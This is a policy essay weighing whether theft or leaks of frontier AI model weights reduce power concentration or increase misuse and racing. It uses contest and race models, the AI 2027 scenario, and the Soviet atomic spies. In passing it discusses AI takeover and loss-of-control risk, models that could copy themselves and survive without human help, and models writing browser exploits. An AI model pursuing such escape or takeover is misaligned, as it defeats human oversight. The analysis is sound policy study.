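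The model was GLM 5.2, which Z.ai had released the month before (Fortune, *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). Without it, the security team would probably have had to examine the attack by hand or ask the closed companies for special access. Either might have worked, but a slower investigation gives an intruder more time. Security researchers value models without safeguards for the same reason. Alan Woodward, a security expert who worries about the risks of publishing such models, accepts that they help professionals investigate weaknesses.

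None of this required a stolen model, and a leaked one might have been a poor choice for Hugging Face. The company would have risked a lawsuit, and it could hardly have given the police its results without explaining how it got the model. The case supports lawful open release, or better access to closed models for defenders, much more than it supports leaks. Criminals and spy agencies worry less about lawsuits or explaining where a model came from, so a leak is likely to help them more than the companies they attack.

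A company that publishes weights deliberately can warn people first. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It also told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before the release, according to Ding and Anderson. Two weeks is a short time for a hospital or a small company to fix its software, but a public leak would give no warning.

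### Why the next model could be different

何 reports that GLM-5.3 wrote a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. British and American government testers also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. The best closed models were thus considerably better at long attacks than the strongest open model of the time. Someone who stole one would have gained an ability that no downloadable model offered, at least for a few months.

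Small improvements in a model's reliability can make a large difference to such an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that all 32 steps must succeed, each with the same probability, and that the attacker cannot retry. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to about 19%, and at 99%, to about 72%. Real attackers can retry, and a human can help with a difficult step, so they will do better at every level. But a long record of failed attacks by weaker models would give little warning of such a sharp rise in success.

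The same reasoning applies to biology, where producing a virus takes many laboratory steps. The AI group's small advantages on individual tasks did not lead to more completed sequences in 2025, but a model that helped more at every step might change that quickly. So the evidence supports a modest estimate of what leaks of recent models would have added for most criminals, who could already download or rent similar help. It gives much weaker support for applying that estimate to a model that can finish a whole attack or guide a beginner through every step.

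## Whether leaks slow an AI race or speed it up

A developer that expects a rival to steal its next model may change its plans long before any theft happens. It could decide that the model is worth less and spend less on building it, or decide that it has no time for safety work and hurry. Weak security could therefore make a race to build powerful AI either calmer or more reckless, depending largely on when the theft happens.

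### A prize that a rival can steal

Some people who want AI development to slow down think weak security helps. If a rival can steal the winning model, the winner will not stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less. Losing is also less frightening, because the loser can take a copy. On this view, a country that protects its models better gives both itself and its rivals more reason to race, since the rivals now have more to lose.

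A standard model of contests puts numbers on the argument. Two equally able rivals each choose how much to spend, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A rival that spends 30 against 10 wins three times in four. The winner gets *W* and the loser gets *Z*. If one rival spends *x* and the other *y*, the first can expect

*Z* + (*W* − *Z*) × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*

Each rival keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. When both do this, each spends (*W* − *Z*) ÷ 4, so their spending depends only on the gap between winning and losing. With *W* at 100 and *Z* at 0, each spends 25, and together they spend half the prize.

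Now suppose the loser steals the winning model with probability *q*, and both rivals then get the same payoff. Winning matters only if the theft fails, so each rival spends (1 − *q*) × (*W* − *Z*) ÷ 4. At an illustrative *q* of 0.6, each spends 10, compared with 25 without theft. If losing would be a disaster with a payoff of −100, each spends 20, compared with 50 without theft.

The effect is weaker when only one side can steal. Suppose a Chinese agency has a 60% chance of copying a winning American model, the Americans cannot copy a Chinese one, and a theft leaves each side with 50. Winning is then worth 70 to the Americans, while losing is worth 30 to China instead of nothing. Each side therefore gains 70 by winning rather than losing, and each spends 17.5.

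The model fits governments better than companies. Covert theft barely reduces the owner's income, which may be why investors still finance companies that admit they cannot keep out the most capable states. Companies also race each other. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a fictional scenario in which China steals a leading American model and the American companies carry on as before, because any that slowed down would lose to the others. If companies set most of the pace, a theft that mainly reduces what governments gain by winning will not slow the race much.

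### When racing stops being the obvious choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a scholarly version of the argument about states in *Against racing to AGI*. They start from the view that a state should race to AGI whatever its rival does, and then twice revise the payoffs, which are numbers whose order is all that matters.

| What a state does | Payoff as supporters of racing see it | After counting the risk of catastrophe | After doubting that the winner can dominate |
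|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races while its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the supporters' figures, a state does better by racing whether or not its rival races. The two philosophers lower the payoff for a mutual race because haste makes it more likely that someone loses control of an AI or starts a nuclear war. They lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that a small lead is enough to dominate anyone. A state might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival that can steal the leader's weights, and has the skill to use and improve them, will seldom fall that far behind. Besides theft, they mention the growing cost of each further advance, and sabotage, the threat behind Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence scheme.

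In the last column, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. The outcome therefore depends on what each state expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no state is certain to race, and that starting a race makes the other side more likely to join.

They leave the payoff for holding back alone at zero, although the possibility of theft ought to raise it. If it rose above 1, a state facing a racing rival would do better to wait and steal the result, which would strengthen their case. They concede that their argument about leads is not conclusive, partly because companies may use AI to improve their defenses.

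*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that restraint serves every state, because theft would cancel some of a leader's advantage and perfect security is impossible. Supporters of racing have mostly drawn a different lesson. Aschenbrenner took the risk of theft as a reason to secure the laboratories and keep racing. Weak security would discourage racing only if governments accepted it, and a government that cares enough to race will probably try to fix it.

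### Six months of safety work

Suppose a leader is six months ahead. If nobody can steal its model, it can spend six months on safety and still finish level with its rival. If there is a 60% chance that a theft closes the whole gap, its expected lead falls to 2.4 months. Its actual lead is either six months or none, and it may not know which.

So a 60% chance of theft cuts both spending on the race and the expected time for safety by 60%. To compare the two effects, we need a model in which rivals choose how careful to be.

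Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled an AI race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. This means that a team does not mind who wins when enmity is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

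When every team knows the others' abilities, the leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to gamble. Call the gap in their abilities Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so that is roughly what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Either halving the enmity or doubling the gap raises its safety level to 0.4.

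Armstrong and colleagues did not model theft, but their formula shows why its timing matters. The gap is again 0.2, with full enmity. If both teams expect a 60% chance that the loser will copy the finished AI, leaving each with half the prize, a successful AI is worth 0.7 to its builder and 0.3 to the other team. The runner-up now has less reason to take risks, and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If the theft instead comes before the AI is finished, there is a 60% chance that the gap disappears and the leader takes no precautions, so the leader's average safety falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

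Late theft works like an agreement to share the winnings, because both make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study such an agreement, in which companies promise in advance to share very large profits from AI. Unlike a theft halfway through the race, this promise doesn't give the runner-up the leader's AI model.

### A race without a finish line

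Early theft seems more likely than late theft. A thief who may get only one chance has reason to wait for a model that can speed up AI research, and that model will usually come before the one that decides the race. The race may also have no end, because each model helps build the next.

The contest model can show what happens then. Suppose every dollar the leader spends counts as much as four of its rival's. With a prize of 100, each side spends 16 rather than 25, because the rival has little hope and the leader has little to fear. A theft that makes them equals raises each side's spending to 25. What happens next depends on whether they expect more thefts:

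- If the next model is as easy to steal, with a 60% chance, each side spends 10, and the race slows.
- If the owner tightens its security and the chance falls to 10%, each spends 22.5, and the race speeds up.

The two effects cancel out when the chance is 36%. By this calculation, the worst sequence is a theft followed by good security, which leaves two equal rivals competing for a prize that neither can steal. This sequence is also likely, because companies and governments tend to improve security after a break-in.

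A thief might use the stolen model in place of its own research. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Chinese company turns its resources to adapting the stolen model, which it plans to release under a new name. Something similar happened in East Germany, where industries that received more of the Stasi's material applied for fewer patents. If the thief stops doing its own research, the leader still sets the pace and the race may be no faster than before, but if the thief uses the stolen model to help build its next one, a second team is working at the frontier.

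Fear of theft can also slow a developer directly, as when Anthropic put off a training run to strengthen its security. Such a delay ends when the new security is ready.

### Knowing how close the rival is

A theft tells the thief exactly how good the leader's model is, and a public leak tells everyone. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's ability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

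| Situation | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity; the widest gap in ability outweighs skipping all precautions two to one | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Full enmity; the widest gap in ability equals the gain from skipping all precautions | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half enmity; the same balance as in the row above | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has no particular reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own ability cuts precautions when that ability is low. When everyone's ability is known, the leader cuts precautions if the runner-up is close, however able both of them are. Which of these last two cases is safer varies. Leaks that reveal teams' abilities are therefore more likely to do harm when rivals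 are hostile and skill matters more than recklessness.

In this model each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others, whereas real rivals can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose over time how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster, and the risk grows with the gap. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, it is harder for both to keep to a safe pace, because neither can be sure that the other is doing so.

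They also find that racing is the only stable outcome when disaster risk, the speed of safety research and the firms' income are all low. A firm with little income has less to lose in a disaster. By that logic, a leak that cut the firms' profits might make them more reckless, which is the opposite of what people who welcome weak security expect.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026) also considers trust between rival firms. When news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. If each thinks the other is probably irrational, they always do. At moderate levels of trust, they might stop at once or never. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) quotes the paper as calling transparency "double-edged" at these levels. Quick news lets a firm wait for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Transparency helps again only when detection becomes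 very fast.

These results give some support to spying on a rival, but much less to stealing its model. A government worried about a rival's secret progress can learn what the rival has without taking a copy. Unlike spying, copying the model closes the gap that might have given the leader time to be careful. A stolen model also shows only what the leader had on the day of the theft, so the thief can badly misjudge a leader that has since made further progress.

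### A theft in a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft of this kind in detail. It is a month-by-month story about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. The writers intend it as a forecast, and say that they aimed for "predictive accuracy" and that it is not a recommendation.

In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. China's leaders expect to succeed in stealing a model only once, so they decide to wait for a better model than OpenBrain's current one. In February 2027 their spies and hackers take Agent-2, which lets OpenBrain improve its methods three times as fast. OpenBrain notices the theft almost immediately. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries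 move forces around Taiwan.

By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain but moving at half its pace, mainly because it is short of chips. American officials focus on winning. China, which fears losing, proposes an arms control treaty without success.

In *AI 2027*, the theft gives China a temporary gain and makes both governments more hostile, and nobody slows down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also treats the theft as the start of a sprint to copy and enlarge the stolen system. But the story can't show how much of this the theft caused, because it has no version in which OpenBrain keeps its weights. OpenBrain was already treating safety as a lesser concern, and the story splits into its two endings, a race and a slowdown, only after the theft. The scenario also has OpenBrain discover the theft at once, which is unlike most of what is known about state hacking. If OpenBrain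 hadn't noticed, there would have been no retaliation, and it would have felt no need to hurry.

Games in which people act out an AI race support the same conclusion. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in every game. Players often stole in secret, and their victims learned near the end that their own lead might have been worthless. Players who are surprised by a theft cannot have been holding back for fear of one. Games and stories depend on what their designers think plausible, so this is better evidence of what experts expect than of how governments would behave.

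### The atomic spies

The closest real case is the Soviet theft of atomic bomb secrets. In 1944, Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, contacted a Soviet agent. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* quoted a written statement he made more than fifty years later, which explained his reasons but did not admit to any specific act of spying. He said he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war, and had planned only to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed.

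According to the Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall*, Hall gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki, and about ways of purifying plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, independently gave the Soviets much more. The first Soviet bomb, exploded in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American design.

Most historians estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The American monopoly lasted a little over four years, so without the spies it might have lasted five or six. The Soviet Union had capable physicists but still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief with a model's weights and enough chips could skip the equivalent of most of that work, so a stolen model might end an AI monopoly much faster.

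If the spies made the world safer, as some people think, they did so by adding at most a year or two of deterrence, at a time when it was weakest. The journalist David Lindorff argues in a book about Hall that Hall and Fuchs ended the American monopoly and so gave rise to mutual assured destruction, according to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024). The two superpowers never fought each other directly, which fits his argument. But the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by the early 1950s anyway, and it could not reliably strike American cities until late in that decade.

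The monopoly also didn't have the effects that Hall feared. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, and its bombs didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Nobody can know whether it would have behaved as well in 1951, with a larger arsenal and a war in Korea. Some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion in 1950, which would count against the spies.

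Other evidence suggests that the theft sped up the arms race. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Five months after the Soviet test surprised them, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The American arsenal grew from a few hundred weapons in 1950 to more than 1,000 in 1953 and over 18,000 in 1960. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device of largely independent design in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. The Korean War and rivalry within the American armed forces also drove this growth, and a Soviet test in 1951 would probably have set off the same reaction, so the spies brought the race forward more than they caused it.

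Early reports about rivals' work had already had a similar effect in Moscow, leading the Soviet Union to do more. The historian John Earl Haynes, in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, describes a message telling Soviet intelligence officers in New York that Britain, the United States and Germany were rushing to build a uranium bomb. The message made the subject a leading priority for their spying.

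Most experts, then and since, have not shared Hall's view of what spreading the bomb would do. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which atomic scientists founded after the war, has written that the "vast majority" of American atomic and political scientists have opposed giving nuclear weapons to countries without them. Their objection is to many states having the weapons, and someone who shares it could still welcome a second nuclear power that ends the first one's monopoly.

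The Manhattan Project case does not support the idea that the risk of theft discourages a race. The Americans were racing Germany and did not know that Hall and Fuchs had given the bomb designs to the Soviet Union. When they learned that the Soviets were a rival, they tightened security and built more bombs.

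## Which effect is larger under which assumptions

A leaked model might stop someone from seizing power, and it might help someone else cause a disaster. It could also make rivals race more recklessly. To weigh these effects against each other, we need to estimate how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. A leak does net good if

fall in the chance of capture × loss from capture

is greater than

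rise in the chance of catastrophic misuse × loss from misuse + added loss from racing

Capture here means that a company, faction or state uses the model to gain lasting control over others. Both probabilities measure the difference a leak makes, compared with the owner keeping the model, so abilities that people could soon have downloaded anyway add little to either.

### A worked example

The fall in the chance of capture is three chances multiplied together:

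1. that someone seeks exclusive control by means of the model
2. that the copy reaches people willing to oppose them
3. that it arrives in time, and with enough chips, to stop them.

The added risk of catastrophic misuse is the chance that a malicious actor gains an ability that was otherwise out of reach, multiplied by the chance that this leads to a catastrophe.

Nobody knows the real numbers. For illustration, suppose the first three are 0.10, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other two are 0.2 and 0.02. The leak then lowers the chance of capture by 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. If the two losses are equal and racing adds nothing, the leak does net good by a margin of 0.002. Small changes to any one estimate reverse this result:

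| Estimate | Value in the example | The leak does net harm if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seeks exclusive control | 0.10 | below 0.067 |
| The copy reaches willing opponents | 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| It arrives in time, with enough chips | 0.2 | below 0.13 |
| A malicious actor gains a new ability | 0.2 | above 0.3 |
| That ability leads to catastrophe | 0.02 | above 0.03 |
| Loss from misuse, compared with loss from capture | 1 | above 1.5 |
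| Added loss from racing, compared with loss from capture | 0 | above 0.002 |

Nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to distinguish 0.13 from 0.2. If each of the first three could be half or double its value in the example, the benefit could be anywhere from 0.00075 to 0.048. With the same uncertainty about the other two, the harm could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.016. We can therefore be confident about which effect is larger only when the circumstances shift several estimates toward the same answer.

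The example ignores deterrence, which would lower the first chance before any leak happened. It also favours leaks by assuming that an opponent with a timely copy always wins and that no plotter uses a stolen copy.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, attempted a similar comparison for deliberate release in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025). He guessed that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly because of a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He thought publication would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his total relies on a higher chance or on worse pandemics.

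Greenblatt nevertheless thought that publication would probably do more good than harm, because it would help outside researchers make AI safer and show the public what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With eight billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so publication would offset a year of pandemic deaths if it lowered that figure by one part in 16,000. An improvement that small is plausible, but so is an equally small worsening, which would add as many deaths. He called the benefit uncertain and declined to campaign for publication.

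Greenblatt's argument gives little support to theft. A spy agency that keeps its copy secret helps no outside researchers and teaches the public nothing. A public leak could help researchers and inform the public, but he notes that companies could provide much of the research benefit by giving safety researchers better access. A commenter on his post also objected that safety researchers had barely used the large models DeepSeek published and mostly worked with smaller ones.

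### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper developed with the help of AI tools, models a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous AI model. It separates potential users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can find a substitute if the developer withholds the model. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, can too, but often more slowly. Opportunists misuse whatever is easy to get.

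Each of the first two groups has a rate λ at which it obtains a substitute, which gives it an average wait of 1 ÷ λ years. The chance that it has one after *t* years is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

At Commey's starting values, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average for a substitute and defenders about 17. After a year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have one. Publishing the model at once would therefore raise the chance of having the ability at one year by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Opportunists, who have almost no other route, would gain nearly 100 points.

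Withholding weights thus delays these defenders more than it delays sophisticated adversaries, but it delays opportunists most. To decide which effect matters more, Commey scores four policies on their benefits minus their harms. A benefit or harm a year away counts about 70% as much as one today. Harm grows faster than the gap between attackers and defenders, and publishing weights carries a one-time penalty because nobody can recall them.

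| Policy | Score at Commey's starting values | Share of 2,048 combinations of inputs in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for chosen defenders, then publication with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Access only through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate how the effects compete and did not estimate them from data, so the shares are not probabilities. Access through the developer scored best in 32.3% of combinations when he widened the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them. It scored best in 2.5% of combinations when the harm from opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when that harm was in the highest quarter.

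A public leak most resembles the policy in the bottom row, since anyone can use the model and its owner has added no protections for public use. It would probably score even worse, because law-abiding firms would avoid the stolen file and gain less. Commey's model barely covers seizures of power. It includes political capture only as part of a one-off cost of keeping a model closed. As that cost rises from zero to the top of its range, the share of combinations in which closed access scores best falls from 25.8% to 12.7%. The danger that supporters of leaks fear most can therefore change the ranking, but it strengthens the case for publication in general, and lawful publication reduces that danger as much as a leak does, with fewer drawbacks.

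A covert theft does the opposite of what Commey recommends, because one sophisticated adversary gets the model at once and defenders get nothing. After that, withholding the model from defenders no longer keeps it from the adversary. At the starting values, publishing it with safeguards would then do net good if the defenders' gain were more than about 0.08 a year on Commey's scale, on which opportunistic misuse of an unrestricted model does 0.62 of harm a year. Without safeguards, the gain would have to exceed about 0.46. A known theft by a state is therefore a fairly good reason for the owner to share the model lawfully, but a poor reason to welcome a public leak.

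In this model, the effect of withholding also depends on security. Commey's rate for adversaries combines every route to a substitute, including theft, distillation and independent development, and the rates of separate routes add up. Suppose theft has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, a rate of about 0.62 a year. Perfect security would then cut the adversaries' total rate from 0.95 to 0.33 and lengthen their average wait from 13 months to three years. Defenders would usually get a substitute first, and withholding would start to delay the adversaries it is aimed at.

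### Five cases

The table applies the break-even test to five situations. Its verdicts assume that the conditions in the last column are roughly as today's evidence suggests.

| Situation | Covert theft | Public leak | What the verdict depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial monopoly, slow progress | Almost no effect | Small net good | How soon a lawful equivalent appears |
| Officials seizing power at home | Almost no good, and harm if the plotters are the thieves | Net good only if opponents already have chips | Who owns servers before the plot begins |
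| One state far ahead of the others | Net good if the thief has chips and nobody races harder | Similar good, with more misuse | How both states react |
| An ability that favours attackers | Harm if the thief uses, sells or loses it | Large net harm | How hard the remaining physical steps are |
| AI that rapidly improves itself | Probably net harm | Net harm | Whether the theft takes away time for safety |

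#### A commercial monopoly

A commercial monopoly would do much less harm than a coup or a pandemic, so even a large effect on monopoly matters little here. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that open models could make concentration in the AI industry less likely by letting more people do research without relying on a few rich companies. A public leak offers some of this benefit, but probably only for the few months before a lawful equivalent is released. Slow AI progress gives competitors time to catch up, but it also keeps a leaked model useful for longer.

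A company might also turn a brief lead into a lasting one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how leaders could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use temporary influence to shape regulation in their favour. Leaked weights cannot undo a patent or a law, so a leak helps only if it happens before the company has used its lead in this way.

#### Officials seizing power at home

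A public leak would reach many people willing to oppose a coup, but few of them could run the model. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the copy reaches willing opponents and a 0.05 chance that they get it in time and have enough chips to run it. If the chance of a coup attempt is 0.10, the leak lowers the chance of capture by 0.0025, less than the 0.004 of added misuse in the first example. If universities, newspapers and regional governments already had their own servers, the 0.05 chance might rise to 0.2, and the benefit would rise to 0.01. The benefit in this case depends more on who owns chips than on who has the weights. Opponents with servers could also run a lawful open model.

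Covert theft does almost nothing to check concentrated power, because a foreign agency could hardly share its copy without revealing the theft. If the thief is working with the people plotting to seize power, the theft makes the concentration worse.

#### One state far ahead

Covert theft is the most favorable case here because the thief is also the leading state's opponent. Suppose there is a 0.10 chance that the leading state seeks dominance, a 0.9 chance that the thief will resist, and a 0.4 chance that the thief has the copy in time and enough chips to run it. The theft then lowers the chance of dominance by 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036. If the thief guards the copy well, the misuse risk might be only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The theft is then beneficial on net unless the harm from worsening the race exceeds 3.5% of the loss from dominance.

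A public leak would protect the same rival but add the full 0.004 of misuse, so it does slightly worse than covert theft. It would do better if the threatened state had chips but lacked hackers good enough to steal the weights. Few states are in that position, since those with many chips usually have capable intelligence services too.

A rival needs chips as well as a stolen copy to become an equal. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China gathers 10% of the world's AI computing power in one zone, about as much as a single leading American company has, but falls behind even after the theft. The military danger can still be sudden. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that cyberattacks are especially attractive because they can let the attacker take control of an enemy's weapons as well as disable them. A rival with the same hacking ability has a better chance of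 finding its own weaknesses first.

The result depends on whose dominance someone fears. People who disagree about that will use different values for the first probability and the size of the loss, and the formula can't settle which values are right.

#### An ability that favours attackers

Suppose a model makes it much easier to spread a dangerous virus, so that a public leak has a 0.5 chance of giving a malicious actor a new capability and, if it does, a 0.05 chance of leading to catastrophe. The added risk is 0.025, about four times the benefit in the first example. A person who favoured the leak would have to think that capture was much more likely than misuse, or much worse.

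Better defences could lower the second chance. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, recommends controlling the physical steps towards a biological weapon, and argues that this works about as well whether or not the weights are public. Greenblatt recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone building a virus from its genetic code would have to buy or make. To bring the risk in this example down to 0.006, such measures would have to stop about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

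Covert theft is less dangerous than a public leak if the thief keeps the model from terrorists. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the thief lost or sold it, a tenth of the risk from a public leak would remain. Code-breaking is an exception, because a state with an archive of intercepted messages can do more harm with it than a terrorist could, and states are also the thieves most likely to succeed.

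#### AI that rapidly improves itself

In his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why he now fears open models less than he did in 2016. Back then, he and others expected advanced AI to be algorithms that anyone could copy, which would make each holder a leading laboratory. However, holders of today's weights can use a model but can't improve on it. This becomes less reassuring once a model can do much of the research itself, though a holder would still need chips.

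Greenblatt sets his own threshold near this point. He thinks publishing weights will probably do harm once models make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or once they can copy themselves and survive without human help. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned in December 2026 against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

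If the model improves over weeks, a thief has little time to steal it and build an effective response, so the third chance falls. An early theft may also remove the months that a careful leader would have spent on safety. If that raised the chance of losing control of the AI by one percentage point, and losing control were as bad as capture, the added expected loss of 0.01 would outweigh the whole 0.006 benefit. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that weak security may calm a race, but this offsets little if governments respond to the risk by improving security.

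A leak might still help if the improvement took years, the leader was reckless anyway, and the rival used its copy to bargain for a slower pace. Each of these is possible, but anyone who welcomes a theft in this case is relying on all three.

### Time to prepare

The examples so far assume that misuse follows once an ability spreads, but societies can prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner points out that each new most capable model costs more to train than the last, while the cost of matching any given ability falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years.

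Toner, a former OpenAI board member, concludes that governments cannot keep a given AI ability, such as help with engineering smallpox, from terrorists indefinitely, and that trying to do so would become more intrusive and less effective each year. She proposes using the time between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to prepare. Governments could help power companies improve their security, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Software makers could build the newest models into their defences before attackers get them.

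Something like this was happening in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic urged immediate adoption of advanced encryption as evidence grew that AI could weaken existing codes. Alexander uses the same idea to reassure readers about open models that might turn against people. He expects companies with safe models to use their six-month lead to warn everyone and plan a response.

A leak can shorten the buffer or remove it entirely. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish first. If they deploy their protection at rate *μ*, adversaries find a substitute at rate *λ*, and the weights become public after *τ* years, it is

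*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The table uses Commey's rate of 0.95 for adversaries. The last column adds the illustrative 5% chance of a public leak each month.

| Buffer | Defenders' average time to deploy | Chance they finish first without a public leak | Chance with leaks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | 50% | 46% |
| 4 months | 2 years | 13% | 12% |
| 18 months | 5 months | 72% | 61% |
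| 18 months | 2 years | 31% | 23% |

With these figures, the defenders' speed matters more than the chance of a leak. Leaks do more harm when the buffer is long, because there is more time for one to happen and more preparation for it to interrupt. The formula follows one typical defender, but a country has thousands of hospitals and power companies, and some of them will be very late to prepare.

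Alexander doubts that governments will use the time well. He thinks they seldom prepare for a threat but react strongly, even excessively, after the first serious incident. He is willing to wait for that incident in the case of criminal misuse, but not AI takeover, because the first attack might leave no chance to respond. He argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack would therefore provoke a ban on open-weight models before a large attack became possible.

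Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the interval. Another weakness is that the first serious incident could be one of the rare pandemics that account for most of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate. A leak makes Alexander's sequence even less likely, because criminals who moved from the best open model to a company's private one would skip the intermediate stage in which a minor attack might have alarmed the government.

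The buffer also has a drawback, because only the developer and its chosen partners have access to the model while it lasts. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* examines Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving important defenders early access to a model with much stronger hacking skills. The post calls the programme a useful precedent, but objects that it lets a few private companies decide who may prepare for threats that could endanger whole states. A buffer long enough to protect hospitals could also be long enough for a coup plot, so who receives early access matters as much as how long the buffer lasts.

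Toner does not expect adaptation to work well if progress is so fast that several dangers arrive together, and she does not apply her argument to AI takeover. The buffer is therefore most useful for the first four of the five cases and least useful for AI that rapidly improves itself.

### Why a serious theft could defeat its own purpose

A serious theft of model weights would probably lead a government to take closer control of AI developers. If the danger is a faction inside that government, the theft would strengthen the people that leaks were supposed to restrain.

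The American government has already intervened over much less than theft. Its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a reported way around the models' safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, which cited national security powers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. She said so before anyone had reported the theft of a frontier model.

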